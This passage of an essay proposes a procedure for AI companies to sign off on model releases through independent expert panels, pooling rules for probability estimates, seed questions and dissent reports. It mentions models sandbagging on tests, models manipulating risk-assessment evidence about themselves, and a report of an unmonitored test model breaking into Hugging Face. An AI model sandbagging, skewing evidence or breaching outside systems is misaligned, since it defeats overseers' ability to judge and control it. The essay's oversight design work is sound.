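A single mistake could still affect several rows. If a model deliberately does badly in tests (sandbagging), the answers on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the model's behaviour could all be too reassuring. OpenAI's remedy is to use test methods that overcome sandbagging, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The organiser should apply one such assumption to every row and state it at the top of the profile.

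The list may also be incomplete, as it was at Oroville Dam. Each assessor should write down how the release could go badly before seeing the company's dimensions. In mid-2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A sign-off just before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

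The company should therefore also go through the procedure before large-scale internal use. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI still regards full safety cases as an aspiration.

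**Choosing the assessors.** Each dimension needs about five assessors, who study only the evidence for that dimension. The engineers who built the safeguards should explain them and answer questions, but other people should estimate how well the safeguards work. American earthquake panels separate proponents from evaluators in the same way. At least half of the assessors should come from outside the company, and the group should have varied backgrounds, because five former colleagues from the same evaluation team would probably make many of the same mistakes.

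AI systems will probably prepare some of the evidence. Anthropic warns that once AI has largely automated AI research, models may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A model should not summarise the evidence about itself. An organiser who needs an automatic summary can use an older model from another developer and have a person check a sample of its output against the original documents.

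**Estimating twice.** Each assessor first privately writes down an estimate and the main reasons for it. The estimate is a probability for a yes-or-no event, or the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for a quantity. A facilitator then circulates the estimates and reasons under code names and asks what explains the largest differences. Barrett and colleagues recommend that both insiders and outsiders challenge a safety case explicitly to find flaws in it. One person on each panel could have that job and give no estimate.

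After the discussion, the assessors answer again, still in private. The organiser should stop after this second round even if the assessors disagree, because further rounds would mostly show who is willing to give way.

### Why the pooling rule must come first

Suppose that a company won't release a model if there is more than a 2 percent chance that, within a year, it will contribute to a single incident causing over $1 billion in damage. (OpenAI uses this amount in one of its definitions of severe harm.) After two rounds, three assessors put the chance at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The organiser could combine these estimates in several ways:

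| Rule | Result | Verdict with a 2 percent limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.7% | Hold back |
| Median | 1% | Release |
| Geometric mean | 1% | Release |
| Leave out the highest and average the rest | 0.55% | Release |
| Take the highest | 10% | Hold back |

People use all these rules, and there is a reasonable argument for each. An executive who wants to release the model can argue that the median protects against wild guesses, and a safety officer who wants to stop it can reply that the median ignores a serious warning. If they choose the rule after seeing the estimates, they are in effect deciding whether to release the model.

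The mean is the best default for probabilities. If the company has no reason to trust one assessor more than another, it can treat each as equally likely to be right, and the chance of an incident is then the mean of their estimates, 3.7 percent. The median would stay at 1 percent even if the highest estimate were 50 percent. For quantities, the equivalent is averaging the assessors' distributions, which did well in tests on expert panels.

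With only three assessors, using the mean lets any one of them block the release alone by answering above 6 percent. With six, that would take an answer above 12 percent. Such a high answer may be a mistake, or an attempt to stop a release that the assessor opposes for other reasons. When the assessors exchange their reasons, the others may catch a mistake, but they won't necessarily catch a strategic answer.

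A company could therefore also decide in advance that if the mean and the median fall on opposite sides of the limit, it will hold the model back until it has gathered more evidence on the disputed point. In the example, the release would pass if the highest estimate fell below 4.9 percent. The company can ask the assessor who said 10 percent which test result would lower the estimate that far, and run that test.

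The limit needs the same protection as the pooling rule. The assessors should not set it, because they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, and neither should the team that built the model. In aviation, the regulator sets such limits. Murray and colleagues cite the American requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent, so for now the company's board would have to choose a limit and publish it.

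### From the profile to the final call

Decision-makers should see the results for every dimension side by side, along with the individual estimates and the reasons given by anyone who disagreed. Barrett and colleagues recommend diagrams because executives may have a limited technical background. For the three estimates above, a good diagram would plot each as a dot on a scale where every mark is ten times the last, with a line at 2 percent. On an ordinary scale running to 100 percent, the dots for 0.1 percent and 1 percent would be hard to tell apart.

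Dissenters should write their own summaries. If the majority writes them, "the monitoring has failed twice in tests" can become "some concerns about monitoring".

The chief executive can still make the final decision, because releases are rare and differ enough from one another that a fixed formula could miss something important. If a model meets every condition and is below the limit, the executive may release it or hold it back. Otherwise, releasing it should require explicit approval from the board, because when assessors overrode formulas for judging offenders, their predictions usually became less accurate. AI executives may not make the same errors, however.

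This rule favours delay, which has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be a good reason to accept a higher risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is lower, so it should affect only the final decision and not the estimates. Scientists and officials on Montserrat benefited from a similar separation.

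Where two people decide together, as at Anthropic, each could write down a verdict before hearing the other's. The record should then include both verdicts, the profile, the reasons for the decision and the conditions under which the approval lapses. OpenAI already documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Such conditions are most useful when they are measurable. For example, the approval could lapse if an outside team gets past the safeguards in under ten hours, or if better tools raise the model's score on a hacking test by 20 points. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability because users often find better ways to get results from it after release.

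Some of the forecasts can be scored within weeks. On 7 August, an assessor could have estimated the chance that OpenAI would conclude by 1 October that Astra met the Critical threshold. An estimate of 80 percent would have received a Brier score of 0.04, and an estimate of 30 percent a score of 0.49 (lower is better). Ideally, outside assessors would determine the outcome, because a company should not score its own forecasts.

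Anthropic already reviews whether some of its past decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. It also pays a third party to check about once a year whether it followed its procedures, though not whether the decisions were good. Scored forecasts would help Anthropic review past decisions and revise the list of dimensions.

### Seed questions about AI models

Companies already have many measurements that could be used for seed questions, including evaluation results that the assessors have not seen. A separate team could run a new set of hacking exercises, seal the results, and ask the panel what share the model solved. It could also ask how long an outside team took to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Constantin, so the panel could estimate how long the alert took in a surprise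 drill.

Assessors could also forecast what happens after release, such as how many valid reports of ways around the safeguards the company will receive in the first 30 days, or how long it will take to fix the first serious one. Counts need careful definitions because the company's own behaviour affects them. If it doubles its number of investigators, it may ban twice as many accounts even though users are behaving no worse. A steadier measure would be the share of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in which a reviewer finds an attempted cyberattack.

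If a model turns out to be much better than expected, it will probably surprise the panel on every hacking exercise. Calleo shows that adding more questions of this kind soon stops helping. If the correlation between the surprises on any two questions is at least 0.25, any number of seed questions gives no more information than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. Correlations of this size are plausible, because forecasters have underestimated AI progress on many tests at the same time. Three questions each about hacking, biology, safeguards, monitoring and users' behaviour would therefore be better than 15 about hacking.

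An evaluation result can be used to test assessors only until they see it, and the company's own staff and embedded outsiders may see it early. Old results are a poor substitute, because knowing how last year's model performed is different from judging a new one. Questions whose answers arrive after release come too late to inform the release decision, but they can build up a record. With four releases a year and five such questions each time, a panel would have 20 scored answers after a year. Under OpenAI's one-year terms, however, members might leave just as their records became useful.

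**Distance from catastrophic harm.** An assessor who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into the chance of a catastrophe, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested. Near misses are closer to the harm. For example, before the Hugging Face breach, a panel could have estimated the chance that a model under test would get into an outside company's systems within six months. But near misses are rare, so a record of them will grow slowly.

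The absence of disasters provides little information either. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of one. The limit is very loose, since ten years without an attack would happen 5 percent of the time even if the chance of an attack were 26 percent each year.

For these reasons, a new panel should give its members' judgments equal weight and use the seed questions mainly to check whether their ranges are far too narrow. If 12 of 15 true answers fall outside most assessors' 90 percent ranges, the executives should know that before they rely on the profile. The panel can consider performance weights once it has a longer record, though even then they would be easier to justify for questions about safeguards than about catastrophes.

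### Is it too slow?

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra overnight, too fast for a panel starting from nothing. But most of the work in running a panel is preparation, which the company can do before the model exists. With the questions, assessors and rules ready, panel members could give private estimates on the first day, share their reasons on the second, and estimate again on the third.

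In an emergency the company should take precautions before convening a panel. OpenAI did not need a panel to pause the riskier work on Astra, but one would be more useful for deciding when to resume it.

Not every release needs the full procedure. OpenAI's framework already exempts updates that can't plausibly reach a new threshold or whose risks an earlier safeguards report covers. For other releases, assigning five assessors to each of six dimensions for two days would take 60 person-days. By comparison, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. People with the right expertise are the scarcer resource. Most of the experts invited to the ransomware study did not take part, so a company would have to pay assessors and keep them on call.

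### Assessors with a stake

Employees may own shares in the company, and their careers can depend on the people who want the release. Managers can also reorganise the assessment teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Slanted estimates could change a verdict. Suppose that six assessors all believe the chance of a serious incident is 3 percent, but the three insiders report 0.5 percent. The mean is then 1.75 percent, which is below the 2 percent limit, so the model passes. Seed questions would not reveal this, because the insiders could answer those honestly. Publishing the insiders' and outsiders' averages separately would at least show the gap between 0.5 and 3 percent.

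Insiders may know something the outsiders don't, so a gap between the two groups does not prove that the insiders are biased. This possibility is a reason to give outsiders the same evidence. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that the public could not see.

Outsiders have interests too, and may want to keep their access or a contract, or to be known for toughness. Anthropic requires that its outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation's chain of command, have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. It also avoids teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, and it could also approve the members of a sign-off panel. That would be safer than leaving the choice to executives, who might not like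 the panel's advice.

### False precision

A figure of 3.7 percent looks exact, but the estimates behind it differ by a factor of 100. The profile should report it as "about 4 percent, with individual estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent".

Using words instead of numbers would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction with a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one with a number, so people learn less from it. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence in a safety case, but found that trying could improve the case. An assessor who has to choose between 1 and 10 percent has to ask what evidence would distinguish the two.

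Developers may also be able to justify more confidence in their claims by making weaker ones. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a model poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the chance of damage above a certain amount is below a certain percentage.

Even this is too ambitious for very small chances of enormous harm. A panel whose members disagree about whether a risk is 0.1 or 10 percent can't show that it is below one in a million. For such risks, the sign-off has to rely mostly on the make-or-break conditions, because a company can test directly whether an outside team gets past its safeguards or whether an alert goes off in time.
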